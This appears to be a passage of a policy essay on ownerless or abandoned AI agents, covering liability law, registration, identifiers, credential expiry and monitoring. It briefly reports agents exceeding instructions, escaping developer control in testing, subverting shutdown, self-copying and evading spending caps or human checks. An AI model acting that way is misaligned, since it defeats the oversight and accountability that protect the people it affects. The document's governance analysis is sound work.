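An evaluation report should start with the people connected to the agent and then give the four criteria as a profile. For the abandoned agent, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whether the system is an agent | Yes, it completed an unfamiliar task on 4 May |
| Who can direct it now | Nobody found; the owner died on 11 January, and court records show no heirs |
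| Who answers for harm | Nobody found |
| Last known instruction from a person | 8 January |
| Control over resources | The host can withdraw the server, which is all the agent has |
| Power to halt it | The host, within an hour of a request |
| Funding | No income; rent paid until December 2029 |
| Persistence | Still running 114 days after the owner's death |
| Date of these findings | 5 May |

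The words "nobody found" matter because a failed search is weaker evidence than a confirmed absence. Staufer and colleagues used separate entries for "None", "None found" and "Not applicable" in their index, and they found no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields.

The entry on who answers for harm should also list any money a court could reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two models of accountability from Hadfield and Koh. One ties each agent to a legally responsible human, and the other gives the agent legal personhood and assets to pay judgments. No legal system has adopted the second for AI agents, but under either model an agent's victims will want to know what money it holds.

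Each entry should state whether it describes a capability, a propensity or the agent's present condition, because these go out of date at different speeds. A capability test remains informative while the model, scaffold and tools stay the same. Entries about people can suddenly become wrong without any change to the software, so an evaluator should check them again every month or so, and immediately after news of a death, a sale or a bankruptcy.

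## The criteria as a legal trigger

An evaluator can stop at a profile, but a court or regulator that finds an agent has no principal has to decide what to do about it. A statute could attach any of five consequences to the finding, and each depends on facts that the finding doesn't supply:

| Consequence | What else the court would need to know |
|---|---|
| Liability for the last known principal | Who that was, and how the agent came to be without them |
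| Seizure of the agent's assets | What the agent holds, and who could hand it over |
| Compulsory shutdown | Who is able to halt the agent |
| Compulsory registration | Who would apply, since a dead owner can't |
| Legal personality | Who would speak for the agent, and what money could pay a judgment |

The criteria help answer some of these questions. An audit of the agent's resources shows what a court could seize, and a shutdown drill shows who could carry out an order to stop, but an injured person couldn't use either to work out whom to sue.

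### Five doctrines with nobody to sue

Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center sorts deployments into three classes in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known. In the third, nobody can identify either. She tests each class against five liability doctrines and argues that all five fail in the third because there is no one to hold responsible.

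Suppose an agent of the third class resells concert tickets, takes $900 from a customer and delivers nothing. Each doctrine sends the customer looking for a different person:

- Agency law charges the loss to the principal, and the customer can't name one.
- Products liability falls on whoever made or sold a defective product, but nobody knows who built this agent.
- Enterprise liability puts the cost of a risky activity on the business that profits from it. Here the $900 went into the agent's own wallet.
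- Negligence requires a particular person who was careless.
- Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the customer still has to find someone who kept or operated the agent.

The failure of strict liability matters most because legislators tend to turn to it when fault is hard to prove. It removes the need to prove fault but does not identify anyone to pay damages.

Rajagopalan's third class includes agents with a hidden principal until someone identifies that principal, so it differs from the class of agents that have none. American procedure lets a plaintiff keep looking for the principal by suing an unnamed "Doe" and substituting the real name later. California's complaint against OpenAI includes "Does 1–100" even though its named defendants are easy to find. An official finding that the ticket agent had no principal could end such a search too early.

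The abandoned agent doesn't fit the third class neatly either. Court records name its owner, but she is dead. Someone the agent injures within a few months of her death could claim against her estate, but by the third year of prepaid server rent, the estate may well have paid its debts and closed.

### The reward for cutting an agent loose

If a finding of "no principal" relieved people of liability, owners would gain by abandoning their agents. Suppose Tomas owns the ticket agent. Shutting it down, with refunds and closed accounts, would cost him $500. If he walks away instead, the agent will run on its prepaid server for another 24 months and cost strangers an average of $350 a month. If walking away ended his liability, he would save $500 by exposing other people to a total of $8,400 in losses.

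Now suppose he stays liable. Let $K$ be the cost of a proper shutdown, $H$ the expected harm if he walks away, and $d$ the chance that someone traces him and makes him pay. He does better to shut the agent down if

$$dH > K.$$

With these figures, $d$ only has to exceed about 6%, so continued liability can work even if most owners who walk away are never caught. It works less well against owners with little money. If Tomas could pay only $1,000, the chance of catching him would have to exceed 50%.

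A deposit that he gets back only on proof of shutdown changes the condition to

$$D + dH > K,$$

where $D$ is the deposit. At $600 he would shut the agent down even if he were certain that nobody could trace him. If he died first, the same $600 would pay someone else to do it. A deposit meant to encourage careful supervision as well would have to be larger.

A statute that used the four criteria to decide who escapes liability could make the problem worse. An owner could work towards a finding that the agent acts without a principal by moving the keys into sealed hardware, deleting the stop command and letting the agent keep its earnings. Each step would bring the owner closer to escaping liability and make the agent harder to stop.

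An owner who destroyed his keys might still profit from the agent. If the agent had issued its own coin, as the Spore.fun agents did, he could keep a large holding and benefit whenever the agent did well.

### AB 316 and the people it misses

Since the start of 2026, California's *AB 316* has barred one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

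Some defendants do try to blame the AI itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Supporters of AB 316 at the University of San Diego (2025) told California's governor that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

The statute removes one defence but creates no new liability. The plaintiff still has to prove a case under ordinary law, and GovBuddy's copy of *AB 316* has a clause preserving every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A developer who can't plead that the model acted by itself may still plead, on much the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

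*Law at the Speed of AI* has a good answer to the second plea. In negligence law, a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so their unpredictability is now part of the foreseeable risk. If Californian judges accept this reasoning, the defence will be very weak in such cases.

AB 316 still applies to a former owner who has abandoned an agent, because "used" is in the past tense and the section applies regardless of who the principal is now. Tomas could still argue that his role had ended before the agent took anyone's money. AB 316 doesn't clearly bar that argument, because it is about his role rather than the agent's autonomy. If a statute made "no principal" an official status, he would have a document to support his argument.

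AB 316 only bars a defence, so it does not help a victim who has nobody to sue. It may also not cover people who have some power over an agent but never developed, modified or used it. The host of the abandoned agent is one example. The foundation that inherited Margit's translation agent could be another, although her will requires the foundation to pay for any harm.

Chains of agents are another gap. Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes one company's agent handing part of a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. No human chose that combination. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. Under its wording, all three probably lose it, since each developed an AI system.

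Srinivasan's point about proof is stronger. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the plaintiff can't show whose agent caused the harm, and the court can't divide the blame. She proposes compulsory logging at every handoff and an identity standard that links each agent to its developer. Legislators could add a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. This would give the plaintiff someone to sue immediately and leave the companies, which have the logs, to argue over how to divide responsibility among themselves.

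### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The case shows how the law treats a rogue agent whose principal is easy to find. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta told reporters that he rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

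The suit's two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

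The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. The state's other requests matter more. It wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

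Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports what Bonta wrote about it in his 22 November newsletter and mentions no ruling. Even a complete victory for the state would not settle what happens when an agent has no principal, because OpenAI has been the principal throughout.

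### Loss of control in other laws and bills

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice also rely on a company that still exists. Both are aimed at developers of the most capable models and treat losing control of a model as a risk for the developer to assess, so they suit an escaped agent much better than an abandoned one. The first public dispute over SB 53 also involves an existing company. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies.

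The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to one of the criteria. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would ban superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions "subverting shutdown commands".

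That phrase resembles the criterion that no human can halt the agent, but it describes how a system behaves or what it could do, rather than whether anyone has the power to stop it. An agent that ignores a shutdown command while its host can still switch off the server would have the trait the bill describes but would not meet the criterion. Ines's trading program meets the criterion without subverting anything, because it has no shutdown command.

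Other listed traits have less to do with principals. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do* (2026) describes two, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to bypass restrictions and hack into computers. Its objection is that today's leading models already have both by the sponsors' own account, so the bill would punish people for what systems might do later. A trigger based on the four criteria would face the same objection if it relied on capability.

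The bill would also forbid anyone to "possess" a banned system, and its criminal penalties extend to recklessness. A host who left an abandoned agent running after a clear warning might therefore face a greater risk of criminal liability than a host who had never heard of the agent.

### Arresting the agent

Leibo and colleagues want courts to be able to act against an ownerless agent directly, as they can against a ship. A judgment could let officials seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The agent would first need what Leibo and colleagues call an address, a stable identity that a court can name. A public register or a cryptographic key could provide one.

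Claiming against the property itself lets a claimant begin without finding the owner, who may then appear. A shipowner whose vessel is held in port must come to court or lose it. An agent's hidden principal would face the same choice if a court froze $200,000 in the agent's wallet. Someone who had hidden to avoid a $5,000 claim would probably come forward, or at least send a lawyer. If nobody came, the claimant could be paid from the wallet.

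An agent is harder to arrest effectively than a ship, which is in one place, is worth a good deal and can't copy itself. Seizing one copy of an agent's software doesn't stop the others, and the seized copy may have no resale value. The abandoned agent has only the remainder of its server rent to take. Ines's agent has trading profits, but nobody else can move them, so a court could award a claimant the money without being able to deliver it. Arrest works best against an agent that holds plenty of money and does not meet the resource-control criterion.

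A deposit with a public body would partly close this gap, since a court could reach the money from the start. Claims could still exceed the deposit, because an agent backed by $600 could easily do more than $600 of damage. Similarly, in a case against a ship whose owner never appears, claimants can generally collect no more than the ship is worth.

### Strays and ownerless property

Legislators could keep the owner of an abandoned agent responsible for it until somebody else takes it over. England's Animals Act 1971 has this rule for animals. A person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes its keeper, so an owner who leaves a dog by the road can still be liable for the damage it does. The same rule for agents would remove most of Tomas's reason to abandon his agent. Hu and Fangting's comparison of abandoned agents to feral animals assumes instead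 that an owner's responsibility ends when the animal goes wild.

Under the Act, someone who takes in an animal only to stop it causing damage or to return it to its owner also does not become its keeper by doing so. Hosts would need similar protection, because a company might leave an abandoned agent alone if it expected to become liable for the agent by isolating it.

Animal pounds also offer a model for a procedure. A pound holds a stray for several days so that its owner can claim it, then finds it a new home or puts it down. A host could similarly suspend an agent, publish a notice, wait 30 days and then either delete the agent or transfer it to someone willing to take responsibility. This would be easy with the abandoned agent, because the host can pause its server without destroying anything, but the procedure requires someone to be able to suspend the agent, which nobody could do with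 Ines's.

When an English company ceases to exist, whatever it still owns generally passes to the Crown, so the company's agent need not be left without an owner. But the Crown can refuse property that would be a burden, such as an agent with debts, no income and a history of cheating customers. A government that accepted such an agent would gain the right to direct it and would have to answer for its conduct. It would be wiser to take custody only long enough to shut the agent down.

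### Legal personality

Legal personality would make the agent itself the defendant. In early summer 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that something with no money to lose and no body to imprison cannot be held to account.

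The more careful proposals are narrower. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can separate, so an agent could be subject to penalties and able to make contracts without being able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity modelled on the corporation. Its starting point is the practical problem of identifying which AI caused an accident when agents can copy, split and merge. The law would treat the A-corp as one actor however often its parts changed, just as an ordinary corporation continues after every shareholder and employee has been replaced.

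This would help with the endowed agent. If the agent cheated a translator, the translator could sue one named entity without working out which copy had sent the email, and a court could collect from whatever assets the entity held. The entity would also continue to exist after Margit's death.

Rajagopalan objects that legal personality alone would provide a name for the court papers but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop. Her historical argument is persuasive. For two thousand years the law has recognised non-human persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, and they have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. New Zealand's Whanganui River, one of Leibo and colleagues' own examples, fits this pattern because its legal status depends on people who have a duty to care for it, whereas an agent without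 a principal has no such person.

Legal personality could also help people avoid blame. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) cites Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's worry about "responsibility laundering", in which people shield themselves behind a supposedly independent machine. An owner could give an agent its own legal personality and $100, profit from it for a year and leave its victims to sue the agent. Idaho and Utah have instead declared that AI is not a legal person.

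Desai and Riedl object to the underlying comparison with human agents. They read agency law as a list of harms to prevent and look for ways to prevent them in software. Agents usually act through APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, and the service's operator decides which requests to accept. A ticket exchange could refuse any sale by an agent that hasn't shown it holds the ticket. This works whether or not punishment would deter the agent. They add that treating software like a human representative helps those who want to argue that it is conscious or has reached general intelligence.

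Their approach prevents harm better than legal personality does, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A customer who lost $900 before the exchange introduced its rule still needs a defendant. An A-corp could be that defendant if the law also required it to have capital, insurance and a human representative with the power to stop it. But most of the protection would then come from those requirements, which a legislature could impose without making the agent a legal person.

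### Attribution without status

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, distinguish what an agent is from whom its conduct is attributed to. Courts already attribute an employee's wrongs to an employer and an electronic system's contracts to the business that runs it. Gervais and Nay would extend this to intention, using a list of factors to decide when a court should treat an AI's action as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

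That is useful in fraud cases because fraud requires deliberate deception. If a company's AI sales agent invents a discount, the company may truthfully say that none of its staff intended to deceive anyone. If the court treats the agent's lie as intentional and attributes it to the company, the customer can win without anyone deciding whether software has a mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution has the same practical effect as legal personality while keeping humans responsible.

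That holds for Rajagopalan's first two classes. In the third, a court could find that the ticket agent had deceived its customer on purpose and still have nobody to attribute the deception to. The deception could be attributed to Tomas after he walked away only if another rule, such as the one for animals, kept him responsible. The two rules would work well together, because attribution would make the agent's conduct count against whoever the other rule kept responsible.

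### Registration before release

A register is meant to prevent the third class from arising. Rajagopalan borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries to design a system with six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. Under this system, a court could trace the chain to a human, there would be money to pay claims, and the activity could be stopped.

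Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, goes further and has registration create the agent as a legal object, much as filing papers creates a company. Owners would have a reason to register, because doing so would limit their liability. Courts could disregard the limit if an owner abused it, as they sometimes do with companies.

If an owner's liability were limited to $10,000 and the agent did $40,000 of damage, its victims would bear the other $30,000 unless a court set the limit aside. The limit could also restore some of the incentive to abandon an agent, since an owner who had already lost the maximum would have no more to lose by walking away. A legislature could avoid that by limiting liability only for owners who keep supervising their agents and shut them down properly.

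The registry in *Law at the Speed of AI* ties every agent to one or more identified legal persons and makes no provision for agents whose ownership is ambiguous. The paper also recommends that organisations deal only with registered agents. An agent would then be of little use to an owner who refused to register it, even if officials never caught the owner. AI Frontiers reports similar proposals, which followed a workshop in August 2026, for identifiers and registration that would let investigators trace harm to a responsible party.

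Refusing to register an ownerless agent doesn't remove it from the internet. The agents that most need a responsible person would be outside the system, along with those whose makers deliberately released them anonymously. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework among the limits of its design. Entries also go out of date when owners die, and some named owners may be nominees. Registration is likely to work much better on forgetful owners than on those determined to avoid it, though there may be far more of the forgetful ones.

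### Drafting the trigger

A drafter could use the criteria to trigger rules without using any of them to determine who the principal is. The rules would apply to anyone who wants to release an agent that has its own wallet or runs on machines its owner doesn't control. Ordinary assistants on a company's online service would be exempt because the company can switch them off.

| Finding | Who has to prove what | Evidence | Presumption | What follows |
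|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent controls its own resources | The owner must show that it doesn't | A trial withdrawal | It does, if the owner fails to withdraw the resources | A deposit or insurance, since a court may be unable to collect from the agent |
| No human can halt it | The owner must show that someone can | A shutdown drill | Nobody can until a drill succeeds | No release until the owner adds a way to stop it |
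| It is self-funding | The regulator must show that it is | Full accounts, which the owner must supply | None | Regular proof that the owner is still supervising it |
| It persists after its authority has lapsed | Whoever wants it suspended must show the lapse | A death certificate, a dissolution record or a series of unanswered notices | The authority continues | Public notice, a waiting period, then suspension |
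| Nobody fills the principal's role | The regulator must show a thorough search | A record of the search and its results | Somebody does, and the last known principal stays responsible | A public custodian halts the agent and pays claims from the deposit |

In the first two rows, the burden of proof falls on the owner because the owner has the logins and can run the tests. A regulator would struggle to prove that nobody can halt an agent, but an owner can disprove it in an afternoon. A mistaken finding before release causes the owner some delay.

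Self-funding creates no presumption and has only a mild consequence, because an agent's income is weak evidence of who directs it. The rule requires the owner to prove periodically that he still monitors the agent, since he may stop doing so if he no longer receives its bills.

For persistence, the burden moves to whoever wants the agent suspended. By then the agent may be running someone's business, and a missed notice is weak evidence that its owner has gone. If the agent were harming people, a judge could order an immediate pause without waiting for the notice period, and hear the owner afterwards. The pause would do little damage as long as the host kept the agent's memory intact.

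The fifth row is the finding of "no principal", which no combination of the other four rows can establish. This finding gives a custodian power over the agent but does not end anyone's liability. If a hidden principal is found later, claimants can sue that person for whatever the deposit didn't cover.

Under these rules the abandoned agent's host would learn of the death from the register or a relative, post a notice and suspend the server a month later, with the deposit paying for the work. Ines's program would never have reached the blockchain in its present form, because she could not have passed a shutdown drill. Margit would have had to give her translation agent a stop command, and could have arranged for the foundation to hold its key. In both cases the rule applies while someone who can change the software is still alive.

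#### Ending duties or adding them

A trigger that ends a person's duties has some justification. It seems unfair to hold someone responsible forever for software they can no longer influence, and people may hesitate to build useful agents if their responsibility for them can never end. The trigger would also let a court close an estate without reserving money for accidents that might never happen.

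But mistakes in applying this legal trigger harm third parties. If a court wrongly found that the ticket agent had no principal, the customers would lose their savings instead of Tomas losing his. He would also have a strong incentive to encourage that mistake, and he would control most of the evidence.

When a trigger adds duties before release, owners bear the cost of mistakes, which is usually small. An owner who would never have abandoned an agent has to run a drill and deposit $600 with a public body. At 4% interest, the deposit costs $24 a year. If each abandonment causes $8,400 of harm, as in Tomas's case, the deposits justify their interest cost once they prevent about three abandonments a year for every thousand agents. Administrative costs would raise that threshold, and the requirement might not be worthwhile for agents that can do very little damage.

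Adding duties doesn't constrain someone who releases an agent anonymously and never registers it. A legislature can make unregistered release an offence, but enforcement then depends on catching offenders and on hosts and payment firms noticing the agents.

Owners also need fair ways to end their continued responsibility for an agent. A sale should end the seller's duties once the buyer has registered and posted their own deposit. A certified shutdown should also end the owner's duties, unless a copy that the owner should have known about reappears. Theft is harder to handle because an owner whose keys are stolen seems to deserve relief, but an owner who wants to escape responsibility could falsely report a theft. The law could give relief only to owners who had passed a recent drill, kept their keys reasonably secure and reported the theft within a day or so, and still hold them liable for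 what the agent did before the report.

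## The criteria as a monitoring trigger

Most rules in a legal trigger apply before an agent is released or after somebody notices it. Few people would notice an agent that keeps running on a prepaid server after its owner dies, so a regulator would have to search for such agents. Most of the evidence is with the companies that sell agents computing, models, payment services and accounts.

### Who can see what

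| Observer | Control over resources | Whether a human can halt it | Self-funding | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Who holds the hosting account | Its own power to stop this server, but not copies elsewhere | Who pays for the server | Last login, and large transfers that might be copies |
| Model provider | Who holds the access key | Its own power to refuse requests | Who pays for the model | Requests that continue with no sign of a person |
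| Payment firm or currency issuer | Who can draw on an account, or just a wallet's address | Its own power to freeze funds | Money entering and leaving this account | Payments that continue after a customer's death, if someone reports it |
| Platform | Who holds the login and recovery email | Its own power to close the account | Sales on this platform | Activity that continues after the owner stops replying |

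Suppose Petra runs an agent that designs logos, and she dies in March. The hosting company is still paid on time. The model provider receives the same sort of requests as in February, the payment firm sees the accounts of a small profitable business, and the freelancing site sees a seller with good reviews. None of them has a reason to suspect that anything has changed. The registrar of deaths knows that Petra has died but not that she had an agent.

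These companies could learn more by combining their records, but nobody can make them do so. The operator of a private marketplace can watch how all the agents in it interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the open internet has no platform between the participants, so it has no operator to monitor them and no natural place to do it from.

An agent that runs downloaded weights on its late owner's home computer has no cloud host or model provider. Its internet provider carries mostly encrypted traffic. Platforms and payment firms may still come across the agent when it sells something, and its bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, but without a name. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that its proposed system can't stop an open-weight model from spreading to outside hardware. The system could only reduce what the copies obtain from participating people and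 companies.

### A hundred agents in a million

Suppose a million agents are running and 100 of them have no principal. A monitoring test catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, although the test sounds accurate. Agents with principals outnumber those without by 9,999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. At 20 minutes per alarm, an investigator would need about 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to find the 90 agents.

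The result depends heavily on how many agents have no principal, which nobody knows. If 10,000 of the million had none, 48% of the agents flagged by the same test would be correctly flagged. A regulator could estimate the number by investigating a random sample, but the sample would have to be large. With 100 such agents in a million, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would show only that the total was probably below about 3,000.

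If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, applying it to the 10,089 flagged agents would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the alarms would be correct. A third such test would leave about 73 true alarms and one false one, but the regulator would then have missed 27 of the 100 agents.

Real checks often make the same mistakes for the same reason. Suppose one test looks for accounts that nobody has logged into for 90 days, and another looks for account holders who don't answer an email. Someone who set up an agent to publish weather station readings and rarely thinks about it might fail both. If 30% of the first test's false alarms come from owners like this, about 3,000 will fail the second test too, along with about 70 others by chance. Only 2.6% of the remaining alarms would be right, instead of the 45% expected if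 the tests' errors were independent.

Comparing account holders with a register of deaths would be a better second check. The register's errors come mostly from clerical slips and shared names, so an inattentive owner is not especially likely to be listed by mistake. The check would miss living owners who have abandoned their agents. For a company's agent, it would need to use the register of dissolved companies instead.

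### Making silence the signal

An agent's permission can also be set to lapse unless somebody renews it. If the owner does nothing, the agent stops, and nobody has to find it among a million others.

Many agents' permissions don't work this way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login system for agents, describes the credentials they usually get as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Anyone with a copy of a bearer secret can use it. An expiry date at least limits how long a copy works.

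*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol, gives a short-lived sub-agent a token that typically expires within minutes. The system rejects any attempt by a sub-agent to pass on a token that lasts longer than its own. This would limit a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes, in which an organisation terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen.

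A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program is still working. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent declares how often it will send one, and a server marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a signal. The extra time allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. This detects an agent that has stopped, but a regulator wants to detect an agent that keeps running after its principal has gone.

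The signal for that has to come from the principal's side. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Deochake and colleagues in which an agent's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent stops sending signals. But the parent may be another program, which can keep sending signals long after its owner dies.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system, AULA, that builds expiry into contracts. A separate program checks each agent's actions against the contracts that govern it. A contract may include a call-home clause, requiring the agent to make contact at set times or in set circumstances. In one example, the agent must call five times in every 24 hours to check how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if no call is answered. The clause is optional, but the checking program also works from a saved set of instructions that is valid only within limits. When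 a limit passes without contact, the agent's authority narrows, pauses or ends.

A call-home clause has the same weakness if a server automatically replies "buy two". It can reveal a missing principal only if a person must periodically renew the permission with proof that a living principal is there.

#### When the silence means something else

If permissions last two hours and the renewal service fails for three, all million agents stop, including some that people rely on for heating or medical reminders. The 100 agents without principals would be hidden among them, because the outage would set off the same alarm for every agent.

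Longer-lasting permissions would remain valid through the outage, and the extra delay in stopping an ownerless agent is usually acceptable. A sub-agent's token can reasonably last minutes, while a principal might renew an agent's permission every 30 or 90 days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also notes that short-lived credentials suit long-running agents poorly because someone has to keep reissuing them.

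Frequent renewal also burdens the people who grant it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who face too many requests get tired and grant broad permissions that the system remembers. Their renewals are then weak evidence that they are paying attention. A token may also expire halfway through a job or remain valid long after the job is done.

Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse and sells the tomatoes, and its permission to act lapses while its owner is in hospital. Ending all its authority on a January night would kill the plants. AULA allows a contract to narrow an agent's authority rather than end it where stopping the agent completely would cause serious loss, so this agent could keep the heating on but stop selling.

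Letting a credential expire stops an agent only where hosts check credentials. If nine hosts in ten refuse agents whose permission has lapsed, an agent can rent from the tenth. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Reducing the number of such agents is still worthwhile, and investigators would have fewer hosts to watch. But expiry may have little effect on an agent with downloaded weights, its own machine and its own wallet.

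### Identifying agents

Ball proposes in Hyperdimensional that every agent, including those with no human user, should have a persistent, unique identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. When an agent acts for someone, everyone it deals with should be able to see whose agent it is. Agents with no human user could trade as long as they obeyed the law. If they committed crimes, they would lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen. Ball would also restrict activities in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating a bulldozer, for agents without a responsible human.

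Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to one running agent or to a whole family of models. With family identifiers, crimes by some agents could get every self-sovereign agent built on the same model blacklisted worldwide. Ball reasons that AI agents will soon do most AI research, and that the threat of blacklisting would give them an incentive to align their successors well. He accepts that the threshold would need to be much higher than one crime. Even so, the penalty would fall mostly on agents that had done nothing wrong, and a rival company could misuse a model to get its whole family blacklisted.

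Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in AI Frontiers, describe a more private version. An agent would show a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's number plate, and a third-party registry would record the legal person behind it. A shop could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for more information before a risky transaction. A neutral party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through due legal process if the agent caused harm.

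This seems better than telling every shop whose agent it is dealing with, and it would give investigators much the same information after a crime. It also relies on voluntary checks, so an agent without an identifier could keep dealing with anyone who didn't ask for one.

#### Why nobody can require it everywhere

Inside a company or a private marketplace, whoever runs the system can refuse entry to an unidentified agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, there may be no one on the open internet with the standing to issue identities to every agent, and the agents are spread over too many jurisdictions for one issuer to cover. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they run but have no incentive to identify other people's. Someone who runs an agent at home has no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to find one.

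Websites once had a similar problem. Let's Encrypt helped solve it by giving away the certificates that browsers use to check a site's identity, and almost every site now has one. No widely trusted equivalent exists for agents. Even if one did, withdrawing an agent's identity would be hard, because no central provider stays in touch with everyone who might check it. An agent with a bad reputation could also return under a new name.

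Ball acknowledges that the infrastructure is far from ready and doubts that the US government could lead the work, since Americans distrust federal identification schemes. Identifiers would also do little to find agents without principals if those agents could pass as people. Ball would therefore give human users unique identifiers as well, which would place part of the burden of identifying agents on people.

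### Limits that don't depend on detection

Qu and colleagues suggest changing the environment in which agents operate instead of trying to regulate each agent. They propose monitoring for unusual patterns in how software acquires computing resources, adding costs to fully automated participation in markets, and checking for humans in sensitive settings.

Monitoring could reveal a chain of servers in which each one rents the next and sends it a large file. That would be good evidence that an agent is copying itself, but an ordinary company's software also rents extra servers automatically on busy days. A fee for each new automated account would slow copying without anyone having to identify the agent, though lawful businesses would pay it too. Checks that a user is human are probably the weakest measure, because capable agents increasingly defeat CAPTCHAs and can hire people to help them pass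 other checks.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends caps on an agent's resources, its number of copies and its total spending. The spending cap is especially useful because it can also limit how long an agent runs. Suppose an agent costs $750 a month to run, and its payment firm requires a person to approve every $4,500 of spending. If the owner dies just after approving, the agent stops within six months, even if nobody reports the death.

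The cap has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A limit in the agent's settings file may not stop an agent that can edit its code. A payment firm's limit would hold until the agent found another way to pay. The Australian report places runaway copying at the edge of what a deploying organisation can control. An organisation that has lost interest in its agent is also unlikely to tighten the caps.

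Hadfield and colleagues would also limit the kinds of payment agents can make and set procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They warn that strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs otherwise. This might restrain an agent on a company's own service, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it.

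### Matching the response to the evidence

If only 90 of 10,089 flagged agents have no principal, a regulator shouldn't suspend them all, but it can reasonably send an email about each one. Suppose 95% of the wrongly flagged owners reply within 30 days, and 90% of the rest reply in the following month, after a spending cap and further messages get their attention. Suppose a search of public records then finds a dead owner and no successor for 60 of the 90 agents without principals, and makes one mistaken match.

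| Evidence so far | Agents without a principal | Agents with one | Chance of no principal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | Contact the account holder |
| No reply for a month | 90 | 500 | 15% | Cap spending and block new copies |
| No reply for two months | 90 | 50 | 64% | Suspend the agent and keep its memory |
| Owner's death and no successor found | 60 | 1 | 98% | Ask a court to seize its assets |

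The costs of a mistake help decide when to move to the next response. Let $P$ be the chance that the agent has no principal, $B$ the harm that a response would prevent if so, and $C$ its cost to a lawful owner if not. The response is worthwhile when $PB > (1-P)C$, or

$$P > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

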